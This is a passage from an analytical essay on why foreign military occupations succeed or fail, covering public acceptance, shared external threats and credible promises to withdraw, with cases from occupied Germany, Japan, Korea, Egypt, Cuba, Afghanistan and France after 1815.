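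Germans also seem to have judged the American occupation by comparing it with the others. In May 1946, 71 per cent of people in the American zone said that they weren't getting enough food to work efficiently. Yet 41 per cent believed that their zone had the largest rations in Germany, and almost nobody thought it had the smallest. Later that year, three-quarters of a sample of 188 community leaders expected the occupation to last at least another ten years, and 76 per cent of the sample said that the Americans should stay as long as they expected them to. These leaders were under American control, so they were hardly a neutral sample.

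Some of the early quiet was probably acquiescence rather than approval. Merritt and Merritt note that grumbling increased even as diets improved, and suggest that Germans may have realised that the military government was less harsh than it had threatened to be. If so, approval fell between 1945 and 1946 partly because Germans had become more willing to say what they thought.

There was also hidden opposition. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–47)* reports that between 10 and 15 per cent of Germans hoped for a strong new Führer or a rebirth of the old national spirit. That is a far larger share than an insurgency needs, but no serious one appeared, so the number of people with hostile opinions is evidently a poor guide to the number who will fight.

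The surveys also fit poorly with Hechter's argument, because perceived fairness and approval of the occupier didn't move together. In May 1946, 89 per cent of people in the American zone thought the ration-card system was fair, against 37 per cent in West Berlin. Yet 90 per cent of Berliners said in April that the Americans had helped Germany recover, against 60 per cent in the zone. Berliners may have blamed somebody else for the rationing, since all four powers then ran the city together. But even within the zone, the share who thought rationing unjust rose from 3 per cent in November 1945 to nearly a third in January 1948, when approval of the Americans was already recovering.

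### Polls in Iraq

Pollsters started working in Iraq within months of the 2003 invasion. In February 2004 a national poll for ABC News and other broadcasters asked a question similar to the German one about humiliation. Iraqis split almost evenly, with 41 per cent saying that the invasion had humiliated Iraq and 42 per cent that it had liberated the country. Kurds overwhelmingly chose liberation, while Arabs leaned towards humiliation. These figures fit Edelstein's judgement that year that a significant portion of Iraqis had never welcomed the occupation as necessary.

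Answers to questions about withdrawal varied greatly with the wording. In the February poll, which offered several possible timetables, only 15 per cent wanted the foreign troops to leave at once. In a poll for USA Today, CNN and Gallup in March and April 2004, which offered only a choice between the troops leaving within the next few months and staying longer, 57 per cent chose leaving. In the same poll, 53 per cent said that they would feel less safe if the coalition left. Many Iraqis evidently wanted the troops out even though they expected to be in more danger without them. They seem to have preferred a risky independence to a safer occupation, as we would expect from nationalism, and that isn't acceptance as defined here.

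The ABC series also tracked support for violence. In February 2004, 17 per cent of Iraqis called attacks on coalition forces acceptable. By March 2007, well after the formal occupation had ended but while foreign troops remained, 51 per cent did. The insurgency was already under way in February 2004, so it began without majority support for such attacks.

Comparing these polls with the German ones is risky because the questions differ and Iraqis were answering during a war. Germans had only the occupier to fear, while Iraqis also had insurgents.

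### Cause or effect?

In Edelstein's account, one cause of success is the population's recognition that it needs the occupier, for example to help it rebuild. But he also argues that people judge an occupation's legitimacy by its results. If it makes them safer and improves their lives, they will come to see it as legitimate, whatever they thought at the start. On that view, acceptance is at least partly a result of success.

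The German figures support both claims. Approval stood at 70 per cent in November 1945, when the Americans had been in charge for only six months and had achieved little. Merritt and Merritt think that many Germans had expected much worse, perhaps because Nazi propaganda had told them that the Allies would strip the country of its industry. The occupation's eventual success can't explain this early goodwill, which faded during 1946, when food was short. Confidence recovered only after the announcement of aid under the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Europe, according to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–48)*. The first part of that recovery, up to January 1948, came before Congress had voted the money, so the promise of aid may have raised confidence before any aid arrived.

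Early goodwill isn't enough to make an occupation succeed. American troops entering the Rhineland after the First World War expected hatred and found almost none. According to the official American history, most of the resentment was on the conquerors' side. Edelstein still counts the occupation as a failure, because the occupying powers disagreed about its purpose and it brought France no lasting security.

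Most of the twenty-four cases have no surveys, so scholars have to infer what the population thought from how it behaved. This risks circularity. If historians read acceptance from the absence of resistance, and an occupation with little resistance is also cheaper and more likely to count as a success, then acceptance and success will be correlated whether or not one causes the other. Avoiding this would require measuring opinion before anyone knows the outcome. That has happened in only a handful of occupations, and the two best documented, Germany and Iraq, differed in almost every other way too.

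Acceptance and success probably reinforce each other. Some initial acceptance gives the occupier time, and how it uses that time raises or lowers acceptance within months. Because opinion in Germany shifted so quickly with events outside the occupier's control, acceptance seems to depend less on a fixed trait of the population than on how people continually compare the occupier with whatever else might happen to their country.

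## A shared external threat

A shared external threat is a danger from outside the territory that occupier and occupied both recognise and fear more than they fear each other. In the late 1940s, for example, many Germans in the American zone disliked parts of the occupation but feared Soviet control more. Edelstein argues that this kind of fear does more than anything else to make an occupation succeed, and he calls it the starkest pattern in his twenty-four cases.

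The argument has four steps:

1. The territory faces a danger from outside.
2. The occupier and the population both recognise the danger and agree about who poses it.
3. The population therefore values protection above immediate self-rule, and tolerates foreign troops for longer than it otherwise would.
4. The occupier, which doesn't want a rival to take the territory, keeps paying for the occupation.

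An external threat is unusual because it makes the occupier and the occupied more patient at the same time.

Each step can fail separately. The United States occupied Haiti in 1915 partly because it feared that Germany would threaten the approaches to the Panama Canal. Germany's defeat in 1918 removed that danger, so the first step no longer held. The Americans nevertheless stayed until 1934, partly to protect investors who held Haitian bonds. An occupier may therefore continue an occupation without an outside enemy, but it then has no protection to offer the population.

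During its occupation of Egypt, Britain worried that France would gain control of the Suez Canal, but Egyptians wanted to be free of every European power. They objected to the British as strongly as to the French, so a promise to keep the French out did little to make them accept the occupation.

The 2004 polls in Iraq suggest that the third step can fail even where people know they need protection, although the dangers there were mainly internal.

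The fourth step depends on how much the occupier cares about the territory. According to Edelstein, an occupier that considers the territory unimportant won't stay just because the territory is threatened.

### The count

Edelstein checked the historical record of each case for a shared external threat, an internal threat to the territory's unity, or neither.

| Type of threat | Cases | Success | Mixed | Failure |
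|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared external threat | Italy, western Austria, West Germany, Japan, Ryukyus, North Korea, South Korea | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal threat | Philippines, Cuba (1906–09), British Iraq, Palestine, Cambodia, Lebanon | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Neither | France, Ili, Egypt, Cuba (1898–1902), Haiti, Dominican Republic, Istanbul, Rhineland, Saar, eastern Austria, West Bank and Gaza | 1 | 2 | 8 |

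None of the seven occupations with a shared external threat failed, and the only occupation that succeeded without one was that of France in 1815–18. But all seven began between 1943 and 1945, so it is hard to separate the effect of the threat from the effects of other conditions in those years.

The last row includes dangers that only one side feared. Israel held the West Bank and Gaza partly to protect itself against neighbouring states, but Palestinians did not see those states as the main danger to them.

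Austria is the most useful comparison because the western and Soviet occupations there covered the same ten years. Edelstein finds a shared external threat in the western zones and none in the east. Austrians in the east were already governed by the power they had most reason to fear. The Soviet army therefore made the western occupation more acceptable and the Soviet one less so. The comparison is rough because the Soviets also took reparations from their zone, which would have made them unpopular anyway.

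The two Koreas are the weakest entries in the top row. Edelstein never identifies the outside danger that North Koreans and their Soviet occupiers both feared, and by his own account much of the South Korean public did not share the fear. The pattern does not depend on these two cases, because moving both to the bottom row would leave five successes out of five with a shared threat and two out of thirteen with no threat of either kind.

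Like acceptance, the perception of a shared threat may partly result from success. Edelstein acknowledges that people are more likely to see a common threat when an occupation is going well.

### West Berlin and the American zone

West Berlin lay about a hundred miles inside the Soviet zone, so its people were closer to the Soviet threat than Germans in the south, who were also under American occupation. John McCloy, who headed the American occupation from 1949 to 1952, recalled that in Berlin "we could do no wrong", while Germans in the American zone were inclined to criticise. He attributed the difference to fear of the Russians.

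The military government's surveys broadly support him. According to German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Trends in German Public Opinion (1945–49)*, about nine in ten West Berliners expected the Americans to stay in the city, compared with seven in ten people in the American zone. More than 90 per cent in both places thought western policy on Berlin was right. Opposition to the Soviets therefore extended beyond the people they were blockading.

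During the blockade, 88 per cent of West Berliners said they preferred their present circumstances, however bad, to uniting the city under the communists, and only 4 per cent preferred unification. This is close to a direct measure of acceptance of the occupation.

The threat alone did not produce this confidence. In July 1948, about a month after the blockade began, more than half of West Berliners doubted that the Anglo-American airlift could supply them through the winter. By October, 89 per cent expected it to. Over the same three months, the share who said they would leave Berlin if given the chance fell from 43 to 30 per cent. People evidently wanted to see that the Americans could protect them before they relied on that protection.

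Berliners' actions are also informative, because they had less reason to tailor them to an American interviewer. They held a city election on 5 December 1948, during the blockade. *The "Divisive Election" in Greater Berlin* (Downs 2016), a transcript of a CBS broadcast from the following day, gives the turnout as 86.4 per cent, with about 150 of the 1,572 polling places still to report. Downs reasonably took this as a vote for western opposition to Soviet policy, though Berliners could oppose the Soviets without approving of the occupation. Better evidence of approval came after the blockade, when rumours of an American withdrawal alarmed Berliners and McCloy announced that he would keep an office in the city.

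West Berliners were also much more likely than people in the zone to support the Social Democrats, and they already had a better opinion of the Americans in 1946, two years before the blockade. That early gap in opinion might reflect fear of the Soviets, who had captured the city in 1945, but it could also reflect the difference between a large city and rural Bavaria.

One trend in the zone does not fit the argument. In January 1948, 57 per cent of people there chose the statement that the Americans should rebuild Germany quickly to stop it falling to communism. By February 1949, with the blockade still on, that share had fallen to 49 per cent, according to GHDI, while the share who wanted Germans to rebuild the country alone had risen from 16 to 20 per cent. If danger were all that mattered, the first share should have risen and the second fallen. Opinion probably shifted because the economy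 had started to recover and people felt less dependent on American help.

### Japan and the reverse course

Yoshida Shigeru, Japan's prime minister for most of the occupation, was a conservative who doubted the American reforms and was anxious for the Americans to leave. In his memoirs, which Edelstein quotes, he nevertheless wrote that the Japanese should be grateful to MacArthur, "if for nothing else", for keeping the Soviets out. Yoshida thought Japan's own communists were too weak to seize power, but he believed that Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, would have become another East Germany or North Korea if Soviet forces had entered it.

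Yoshida's attitude is a good example of acceptance, but he was writing after Japan had become an American ally. One conservative's memoirs are also weak evidence of public attitudes.

The Cold War made the occupation less attractive to many other Japanese. According to the historian John Dower, leftists and liberals commonly saw the Americans as an army of liberation until 1947, and expected a democratic revolution under their protection. The United States then largely abandoned its original goals of democratisation and demilitarisation. It began purging communist officials and came to see Japan almost entirely in terms of its struggle with the Soviet Union. This change, which historians call the "reverse course", disillusioned many people who had welcomed the early reforms.

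Edelstein concludes that the occupation of Japan succeeded despite this discontent only because of a shared sense of Soviet threat, the new constitution and the country's own industrial resources. If he is right, the Soviet threat helped both to cause the discontent and to contain it. An occupier that fears an outside enemy has a reason to stay, but also a reason to drop the policies that made it welcome.

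### South Korea

After 1945 the Soviet army held the northern half of Korea, so South Koreans were closer to the Soviet threat than the Japanese were. Yet the American occupation of South Korea went much worse than the occupation of Japan. According to Edelstein, the elite the Americans supported shared their view of the Soviet Union, partly from conviction and partly to keep American support. Ordinary Koreans were more sceptical of the United States and its conservative allies. Few of the many political parties thought an American occupation, or protection from a supposed Soviet threat, would lead to independence.

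The foreign enemy that many Koreans feared most was Japan, which had ruled them for thirty-five years. Mathewson (2013) argues in *An Occupation with Democratization* that the United States seemed to Koreans to be friendly with Japan. The Americans kept the colonial-era police force, and in 1948 they began to signal that they would rearm Japan, but they made no firm commitment to defend South Korea against the north.

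Resistance to the American occupation of southern Korea was severe. During a wave of strikes in September 1946, about 3,000 strike-breakers joined 3,000 police and youth-group members in attacking 3,000 strikers in Seoul's rail yards. The unrest grew into a revolt across the south, involving tens of thousands of people. General John Hodge, the American commander, sent in tanks and declared martial law, but the riots continued well into November. In 1948 a protest on the island of Jeju against elections turned into a guerrilla war that killed 40,000 people, by the estimate Mathewson uses. The violence there peaked after the occupation formally ended that August.

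American fear of communism made these problems worse. The occupation authorities supported almost any group that was not communist, whether or not most Koreans supported it. This alienated people who might have accepted American protection under a government they trusted more.

North Korea's invasion in June 1950 proved that the threat to South Korea was real, though many South Koreans had discounted it. Yoshida and others in Japan feared a threat that may have been much smaller. How people see a threat evidently depends on their history and on who is warning them, as well as on where the foreign army is.

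### Threat without protection

Mathewson uses South Korea to argue that an external threat helps only if the occupier protects people from it. In his view, the occupier is almost certainly the greatest danger the population faces at the start of every occupation, because it is usually a recent enemy, is much stronger than the territory, and already has troops there. To win people over, it has to provide enough security and other benefits to outweigh the threat it poses. He calls the amount by which the benefits exceed that threat the "marginal value" of the occupation.

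The surplus depends on whether the occupier's policies make people's lives better or worse, how hostile other states are, and whether the occupier opposes the territory's enemies or helps them. Without a hostile neighbour, the occupier has no external protection to offer. If there is one, the occupier can gain a lot by confronting it, but greatly damages its own standing by siding with it.

The occupier also has to convince people that it will keep its word. Public statements are easy to make, so they persuade few people. Alliances persuade more, and military action persuades the most. Mathewson adds that people react more strongly to losses than to gains, and that early behaviour matters most because people know least about the occupier then. An occupier that starts badly will therefore struggle to recover.

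He examines whether a democracy imposed by the occupier survives, whereas Edelstein judges success by the occupier's interests. Security and prosperity should help democracy survive by strengthening moderate parties and making extremists less appealing. He counts a democracy as surviving if it scores at least +5 on Polity IV, a widely used rating of how democratic governments are, for up to twenty years. He also looks for signs of instability, such as political violence, paramilitary recruitment and votes for anti-democratic parties.

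Of the four cases Mathewson compares, West Germany and Japan were stable, while South Korea and Germany after the First World War were not. In Germany after the First World War, the French and Belgian authorities supported separatists in the Rhineland and a Polish insurgency, and pro-democratic parties lost heavily. Unrest declined after the Locarno agreement of 1925, in which Germany and its western neighbours accepted their common borders. Most of West Germany's limited unrest occurred in the first years, before the western Allies stopped dismantling factories and brought the country under their protection.

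Japan fits Mathewson's theory less well. The Communist Party increased its seats in the lower house from 4 to 35 in the election of January 1949, although the theory implies that extremists should have been losing support, because the United States was already helping the economy and treating Japan as a future ally. Mathewson suggests that the benefits may have taken time to affect voters. Another explanation is that the reverse course, the American shift to the right, gave left-wing voters a reason to protest.

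His evidence from within South Korea is weak. He points to a calm period in the spring and summer of 1947, when Washington was considering more aid, and he admits that this case is hard to test because American policy varied little. But the calm followed a revolt that the Americans had put down with tanks and martial law, so it could easily have been acquiescence.

The comparison between the four cases is more persuasive, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from protection, because West Germany and Japan received both protection and economic help, while South Korea received little of either. Mathewson recognises that soaring prices and food shortages probably contributed to the Korean unrest.

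Mathewson also claims to correct Edelstein, who he says blames the Korean failure on the absence of a foreign threat. But in his 2004 article, Edelstein codes South Korea as facing a shared external threat and attributes the mixed result to popular resistance. Mathewson's actual contribution is an explanation of why the public did not share the elite's fear.

### Why internal threats divide people

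A foreign army at the border can threaten everyone in a territory, but when the danger comes from inside, one group fears another and the occupier needs to win over both. Protecting one group may gain its support, but the other will see the occupier as an obstacle.

Edelstein thinks an occupation can overcome an internal threat only if two conditions are met. The groups must all see value in keeping the territory together under the occupier's protection, and the occupier must believe that a break-up would endanger its own security. The first condition is especially hard to meet, because a group that wants independence or control of the government has little reason to value the existing arrangement.

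Rival local factions can also fight over the occupier's protection and use the occupier against each other. Cuba's Liberals lost the 1905 elections to the Moderates. The terms on which the United States had left in 1902 allowed it to return if disorder broke out, which gave the Liberals an incentive to cause it. The Americans returned in 1906.

Neighbouring states can deepen these divisions if they claim part of the territory. In Bosnia, where NATO troops arrived in 1995, Serbian and Croatian claims threatened the country as a whole, but Bosnian Serbs and Croats who would rather have joined those states had no reason to want protection from them. In 2004 Edelstein predicted that occupations facing both internal and external threats, such as those in Bosnia and Iraq, were more likely to fail. Bosnia has not returned to war, but foreign peacekeepers were still there more than twenty-five years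 after the first ones arrived, which is a poor result for an occupier that wants to leave.

None of the six occupations with an internal threat was a clear success, which also fits badly with Hechter's suggestion that an outsider may have an advantage in a divided society. But these territories would have been hard for anyone to govern, so the failures do not show that a native government would have done better.

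### Can an occupier exaggerate a threat?

Since the argument depends on what people believe, an exaggerated threat could work as well as a real one. Japan may be an example. Edelstein notes that Yoshida's gratitude may have been unwarranted, because evidence suggests that Stalin had abandoned Japan to the United States and was concentrating on Central and Eastern Europe.

Yoshida's fear had some basis, though. In August 1945 Stalin asked to occupy the northern half of Hokkaido, and he dropped the plan after President Truman refused. The danger of a Soviet landing was probably real for a short time that summer and much smaller for the rest of the occupation. If so, the fear kept helping the Americans after most of the danger had passed.

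In Germany, the Americans produced much anti-Soviet propaganda, but Germans also had independent sources of information about the Soviets. In October 1946, refugees from the Soviet zone and people displaced or expelled from Eastern Europe made up about 16 per cent of the American zone's population. In a West German poll in June 1950, 95 per cent of those who had been in the Soviet zone during the occupation remembered their experiences as unpleasant, compared with 49 per cent of those who had been in the American zone. People who had left the Soviet zone were likely to be its harshest critics, but they were also the ones other West Germans met.

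Occupations have gone worse where people had no such reasons to believe the occupier's warnings about an outside threat, as in Egypt and South Korea. An occupier can probably strengthen a fear that people already have, but none of these cases shows an occupier creating a useful fear where none existed.

Local leaders can exaggerate a threat too, as some of the South Korean elite may have done to keep American support. An occupier that relies on such leaders to judge public opinion may conclude that the whole population wants its protection, when it is mostly the politicians dependent on that protection who are afraid.

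## How long occupiers stay, and promises to leave

A shared enemy makes people more patient, and occupiers need patience because the work usually takes longer than they expect. American leaders thought the occupation of Japan would last no more than two or three years, but it lasted almost seven. Edelstein sees this as part of a general dilemma. Stabilising a territory takes years, although three of the seven occupations he counts as successes took four years or less, and an occupier that leaves too soon may have to come back. But each extra year makes the occupied population more resentful, which may lead to a revolt, and makes the occupier's own public less willing to pay.

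### The three stages of a failing occupation

In the first stage, the occupier's leaders realise that the job is harder than they thought. They may have played down the difficulty to build support for the occupation, or honestly overestimated how easily they could win people over. The Americans made this mistake in Japan too, so an occupation can recover from it.

In the second stage, costs and resentment grow, but leaving also becomes harder because the territory comes to depend on the occupier, and the occupier acquires investments and political allies there. In Haiti, for example, American capital became critical to the economy.

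In the third stage, the occupier has to choose between leaving and staying. Edelstein writes that "Stay or go, the occupying power has failed." If it leaves, it may have achieved little and may need to intervene again. If it stays, the occupation starts to turn into colonial rule, which brings more resentment and expense.

McPherson (2014) argues in *A Subtle Alchemy* that a long occupation can also leave a country worse at governing itself, drawing on the American occupations of Haiti, Nicaragua and the Dominican Republic. The Americans hoped to replace strongmen with orderly, lawful government. They built roads and collected weapons but gave local people no leading role in the work. One Haitian complained that Haitians knew less about self-government than they had in 1915, "because we have lost the practice of making our own decisions". As the Americans left, the new governments fired competent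 officials and hired friends and relatives. Dominicans rejected every American plan for withdrawal until one allowed the old strongmen to return to power.

If McPherson is right, extra years don't always bring an occupier closer to a safe exit, which makes the dilemma worse than Edelstein suggests. But McPherson's three examples are all small, poor countries where Americans made many of the decisions. Japan's ministers and civil servants kept running their country throughout the occupation, so they stayed in practice.

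### Why people doubt a promise to leave

People who expect to get their country back soon have less reason to fight for it, so an occupier benefits from promising to leave whether or not it intends to. This is an example of a commitment problem, in which someone would gain from making a binding promise but has no obvious way to make one.

Let *V* be what staying past the promised date is worth to the occupier, after subtracting the cost of the garrison. Let *C* be what it would cost the occupier to break the promise. People have good reason to believe the promise if:

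*C* > *V*

Suppose that a canal is worth 10 a year to the occupier and the garrison costs 4, so the net value of staying, *V*, is 6. Breaking the promise to leave would cause some protests abroad and awkward questions in parliament, which the occupier counts as a loss of 2. Since 2 is less than 6, the occupier will stay, and the population can work this out too.

The occupier can make its promise more believable by raising *C* or lowering *V*. If it brings in allies who would be furious if it stayed, and that quarrel would add 5 to *C*, then *C* rises to 7 and the occupier will leave. If it hands the police and army over to a local government, it would need a much larger garrison to keep control against that government's wishes. If that garrison costs 9, *V* falls to 1 and even the original penalty of 2 is enough to make the occupier leave.

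Honest intentions don't solve the problem, because *V* can change. An occupier may sincerely plan to leave, but ten years later a rival may have appeared and the canal may be worth twice as much.

Many occupiers stay for a long time. *Concluding Conquest* (2017), a dissertation on how occupations end, counts forty-two that began between 1945 and 2014, thirteen of which were ongoing. It attributes the endings to changes in the occupier's costs and benefits, which fits the inequality above. However, its list includes cases such as Morocco's control of Western Sahara, where the occupier claims the territory and never promised to give it up.

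### Egypt and Cuba

By one count that Edelstein cites, the British government declared its intention to leave Egypt nearly 120 times between 1882 and 1907, but it did not leave until the 1950s.

The early promises were probably sincere. Edward Malet, the British consul general in Cairo before the invasion, confessed his "repugnance to a war engaged on behalf of bondholders". Prime Minister William Gladstone said that an indefinite occupation would be "absolutely at variance with all the principles and views of Her Majesty's Government". But British leaders soon feared that if they left, Egypt would collapse into chaos, end up with a hostile government or fall under the control of a European rival. Evelyn Baring, consul general from 1883 to 1907, wrote in 1886 that the country was "not civilised enough to walk by itself". By 1890 he was joking that many Britons arrived with "evacuation on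 the brain", but that all those he had seen changed their minds in Egypt.

Britain faced few consequences for decades for breaking the promise, because Egyptians had no way to enforce it. When Abbas II, a more nationalist khedive (the hereditary ruler), succeeded his father in 1892, the British tightened their control. They also restricted higher education to slow the growth of nationalism. Repeating the pledge could not make it more believable, since Britain could break each new declaration as easily as the first.

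The United States made a stronger promise about Cuba. In April 1898, as Congress prepared to authorise war against Spain, some members worried that the United States would annex the island, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center. Senator Henry Teller proposed an amendment to the war resolution that disclaimed any intention to control Cuba "except for pacification thereof" and promised to leave the island to its people afterwards. Because Congress put this promise into law, a president who wanted to keep Cuba would have had to fight Congress over it. But the amendment let the United States decide when Cuba was pacified. President William McKinley's own condition for leaving, "complete tranquility in the island and a stable government inaugurated", was just as vague.

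By 1900 the administration wanted to leave Cuba. It faced a postal scandal there, a war in the Philippines and an upcoming election. In March 1901 Congress set its terms in the Platt amendment (text in the National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)*). It quoted Teller's promise and authorised the president to keep it once Cuba accepted a list of conditions in its constitution or an attached ordinance. Cuba had to let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence and maintain an adequate government. It also had to provide land for American naval bases, limit its public debt, and avoid treaties that might impair its independence. The Cuban constitutional convention reluctantly agreed, and the Americans formally withdrew on 20 May 1902, according to EBSCO.

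The United States kept its promise to withdraw from Cuba, but the country got much less than full independence. Edelstein argues that people want a government that is independent as well as native, and a promise to withdraw does not guarantee independence.

The right to intervene gave the Liberals their incentive to cause disorder, but the government they were rebelling against also helped bring the Americans back. In 1906 the American secretary of war reported, in the *Telegram from William H. Taft to Theodore Roosevelt*, that President Tomás Estrada Palma and his whole government planned to resign. Taft advised Roosevelt to use the Platt amendment to take control, and the second occupation lasted until 1909. The United States intervened again in 1912, 1917 and 1920, and the amendment stayed in force until 1934.

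Edelstein doesn't think the evidence shows whether a struggling occupier should stay, as Britain did in Egypt, or leave, as the United States did in Cuba. His figures suggest that leaving required fewer soldier-years. The two occupations of Cuba used roughly 200,000 (45,000 troops for four years, then 6,000 for three). A garrison of just 5,000 in Egypt would have reached that total in forty years, and Britain stayed for more than seventy. The United States also kept its naval base at Guantánamo Bay, while Britain lost its bases in Egypt. These numbers are very rough, because troop levels varied a lot and the Cuban total excludes later interventions there.

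### Deadlines

The simplest way to make a promise to leave more definite is to name a date. Edelstein thinks deadlines are usually either not credible or counterproductive. If the occupier is firmly in control, it may face only some criticism at home for ignoring its deadline. If people believe the date, anyone who dislikes the new order has a good reason to wait quietly until the troops have gone.

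Under the Dayton agreement of 1995, NATO's first peacekeeping force in Bosnia was to leave after twelve months. Jane Sharp, whom Edelstein quotes, judged that the schedule "encouraged former enemies to prepare for the next battle". NATO then replaced this force with another and stayed, so the deadline had both encouraged people to wait and turned out to be false. Breaking it may have been the right decision, since Bosnia has not gone back to war.

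There is better evidence from Afghanistan that insurgents wait for foreign troops to leave. Between 2011 and 2014, the NATO-led force handed responsibility for security to Afghan forces, one group of districts after another. *Security Transitions* (Fetzer, Souza and colleagues, 2021) uses this staggered timetable to compare districts at different stages, drawing on declassified conflict records and quarterly surveys of how safe residents felt. Insurgent violence fell sharply when responsibility passed to Afghan forces, then surged when the foreign troops physically left. The researchers argue that the insurgents held back to make it easier for the foreigners to go, and planned to take advantage afterwards. In slides on the same research, they call this "lying low" and say that it happened again with the 2020 peace deal.

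They describe the pattern as consistent with this strategy but don't show that insurgent commanders chose it. Violence might also rise after a base closes because the remaining Afghan forces are weaker, but that doesn't explain why it fell first. A commander who saw the fall would have concluded that the handover was working.

On 29 February 2020, the United States signed a deal in Doha with the Taliban, the insurgents it had driven from power in 2001. Calling the American presence an occupation by then is debatable, because the troops were supporting a recognised Afghan government, but the problem of how to leave was the same. Craft (2020) gave the UN Security Council the full text in *Letter dated 6 March 2020 from the Permanent Representative*. Under the deal, all foreign troops would leave within fourteen months. In the first 135 days, the United States would cut its force to 8,600 and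 the coalition would leave five bases. The American force numbered about 13,000 at the time, according to the Associated Press' *Read the full U.S.-Taliban peace deal* (2020). The remaining troops would leave over the following nine and a half months if the Taliban kept its commitments.

Those commitments were about terrorism. The Taliban promised not to let al-Qaeda or anyone else use Afghan soil to threaten the United States and its allies. It did not promise to stop fighting the Afghan government, which was not a party to the agreement. A permanent ceasefire was only an item on the agenda for later talks between Afghans.

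The government in Kabul fell in August 2021. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, found that the decision to leave had destroyed the morale of Afghan soldiers and police. They had relied on the Americans to prevent large-scale losses and to make sure that their own government paid them. The Americans carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019 but limited them after signing their deal with the Taliban. Districts fell one after another as Taliban attacks and negotiated surrenders spread. Edelstein objects that deadlines encourage an occupier's enemies to wait, and in Afghanistan the deadline also discouraged the occupier's allies from fighting.

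SIGAR's 2022 interim report called the decision to withdraw the single most important factor in the collapse. The final report gives more weight to older problems. After twenty years and nearly $90 billion, Afghan forces still depended on American air power, maintenance and logistics, and nobody expected the Afghan air force to support itself before 2030. The report also says the United States never committed to staying long enough to build a self-sustaining army, which had taken decades in South Korea. The Defense Department, which had mostly declined to answer SIGAR's questions, disputed some of the conclusions. Still, it seems unlikely that moving the deadline by a year or two would have saved an army that needed another ten years of support.

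### Handing back power in steps

Edelstein prefers contingent withdrawal, in which the occupier sets no fixed date and gradually returns powers as long as the population cooperates. Opponents then have no deadline to wait for, and people who cooperate see some results.

His clearest example is Allied policy in Italy after the surrender of 1943. As the front moved north, the Allies gave Italians more control over the territory behind it if they helped remove fascists from public life and did not resist the advancing troops. This showed Italians further north what they could expect. It also suited the Allies, who wanted to use their soldiers for fighting rather than governing southern Italy. *V* was already low in the south, so the promise was fairly easy to believe.

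The western Allies took a similar step when they allowed a West German state in 1949 but kept significant control over its military and foreign policy. Taking power back from an elected parliament would have badly embarrassed governments that said they were defending democracy against the Soviet Union. Each such step makes the promise of the next one more believable because it makes going back politically harder.

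The occupation of France in 1815–18 shows the value of tying withdrawal to a condition that both sides can check. The historian Christine Haynes describes the arrangement in Securing Europe's *Guaranteeing Security*. After Napoleon's defeat at Waterloo, about 1.2 million foreign troops spread over two-thirds of France, and many of them looted and attacked civilians. The peace treaty of November 1815 replaced them with an "occupation of guarantee" by 150,000 men along the north-eastern frontier. Before the occupation could end, France had to pay for the troops' upkeep, settle the claims of Allied subjects, and pay an indemnity of 700 million francs.

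The Allies also wanted a stable French government, and in 1816 their ambassadors pushed King Louis XVIII to dissolve a parliament dominated by extreme royalists. Moderates gained seats in the next elections, and the new parliament passed reforms, including a budget reform that helped France pay what it owed. By early 1818 the French had convinced the Allies that France was stable and solvent, and the troops left that November, two years ahead of schedule. The occupation was still a heavy burden, and Haynes records murders and rapes by soldiers as well as dances and shared dinners. But the French knew what they had to do to end the occupation, and they got the troops out sooner by paying faster.

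A condition for leaving is much harder to reinterpret when it is a sum of money than when it is "complete tranquility" or Baring's view of whether Egypt could walk by itself yet. When only the occupier can judge whether a condition has been met, it can always find another reason to stay.

Conditions can also fail because the occupier leaves before they are met, as happened in Afghanistan. The Department of War's *Afghan, U.S., NATO Officials Call Declaration a Path for Peace* reports that on the day of the Doha agreement, the Afghan president, the American defence secretary and the head of NATO all said that any withdrawal would depend on conditions. In April 2021 President Biden nevertheless announced a complete withdrawal by 11 September. According to an article in The Express Tribune, the parties had not yet met other conditions, such as a dialogue between Afghans.

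Contingent withdrawal works only if the occupier prefers to leave when people cooperate and to stay when they don't. Suppose again that breaking the promise lowers the occupier's payoff by 2. If staying is worth 1 when people cooperate and 6 when they don't, the occupier will leave if they cooperate and stay if they don't, so they have a reason to cooperate. But resistance also lowers the value of staying. If fighting lowers it to minus 3, the occupier will leave whatever people do, and the condition gives them no reason to cooperate. After almost twenty years of war, the Taliban had good reason to think that the United States was in this position.

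Contingent withdrawal seems to work best where there is little initial resistance, as in Italy and West Germany, and worst where the occupier most needs leverage. Edelstein also warns that it requires trust on both sides, which is scarce just after a war.

### Sharing control with other states

An occupier can also make its promise to leave more believable by bringing in other countries. They share the cost, which makes the occupier's own voters more patient. They may also object if it tries to stay, and a group of states is less likely than a single one to be building an empire. Edelstein finds this argument more convincing than the common one that multilateral occupations are more legitimate, because he thinks people judge legitimacy by results. The American occupation of Japan, for instance, was essentially unilateral, but Japan's neighbours welcomed it because it kept Japanese militarism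 under control.

The French leader Georges Clemenceau used the credibility argument after the First World War, when he insisted on a joint occupation of the Rhineland to reassure Germans and other states that France was not trying to expand. But the occupiers never agreed on what they wanted. France wanted to prevent any new German threat and briefly supported independence for the Rhineland. Britain worried about French ambitions as much as about German revenge. The United States was unsure of its purpose there and mainly wanted to leave. The Americans left in 1923, the British in 1929 and the last French troops in June 1930, well before the agreed fifteen years were up.

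The multilateral occupations of France and the Rhineland both ended early. The Allies left France because they had achieved their aims, while the Rhineland coalition broke up without making France or Europe secure. A credible promise to leave may reduce resistance, but it doesn't give the occupiers a common purpose.

Nine of the twenty-four occupations Edelstein studied involved several occupying powers or had the approval of a body such as the League of Nations. Four of these succeeded, two had mixed results and three failed. The other fifteen produced three successes, two mixed results and ten failures. Multilateral occupations did better, but three of their four successes date from the 1940s, when occupations in general went better. Multilateral involvement is also a weaker sign that an occupier will leave when the occupier is very powerful, because it can ignore its partners and stay.

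### How credible guarantees have fared

Edelstein rates how credibly each occupier signalled that it would leave. He considers four signals and concludes that one of them, governing through local officials, makes little difference to credibility.

| Credibility | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (6) | 4: France, Italy, western Austria, West Germany | 1: Saar | 1: Rhineland |
| Medium (6) | 3: Japan, Ryukyus, North Korea | 1: Palestine | 2: Istanbul, British Iraq |
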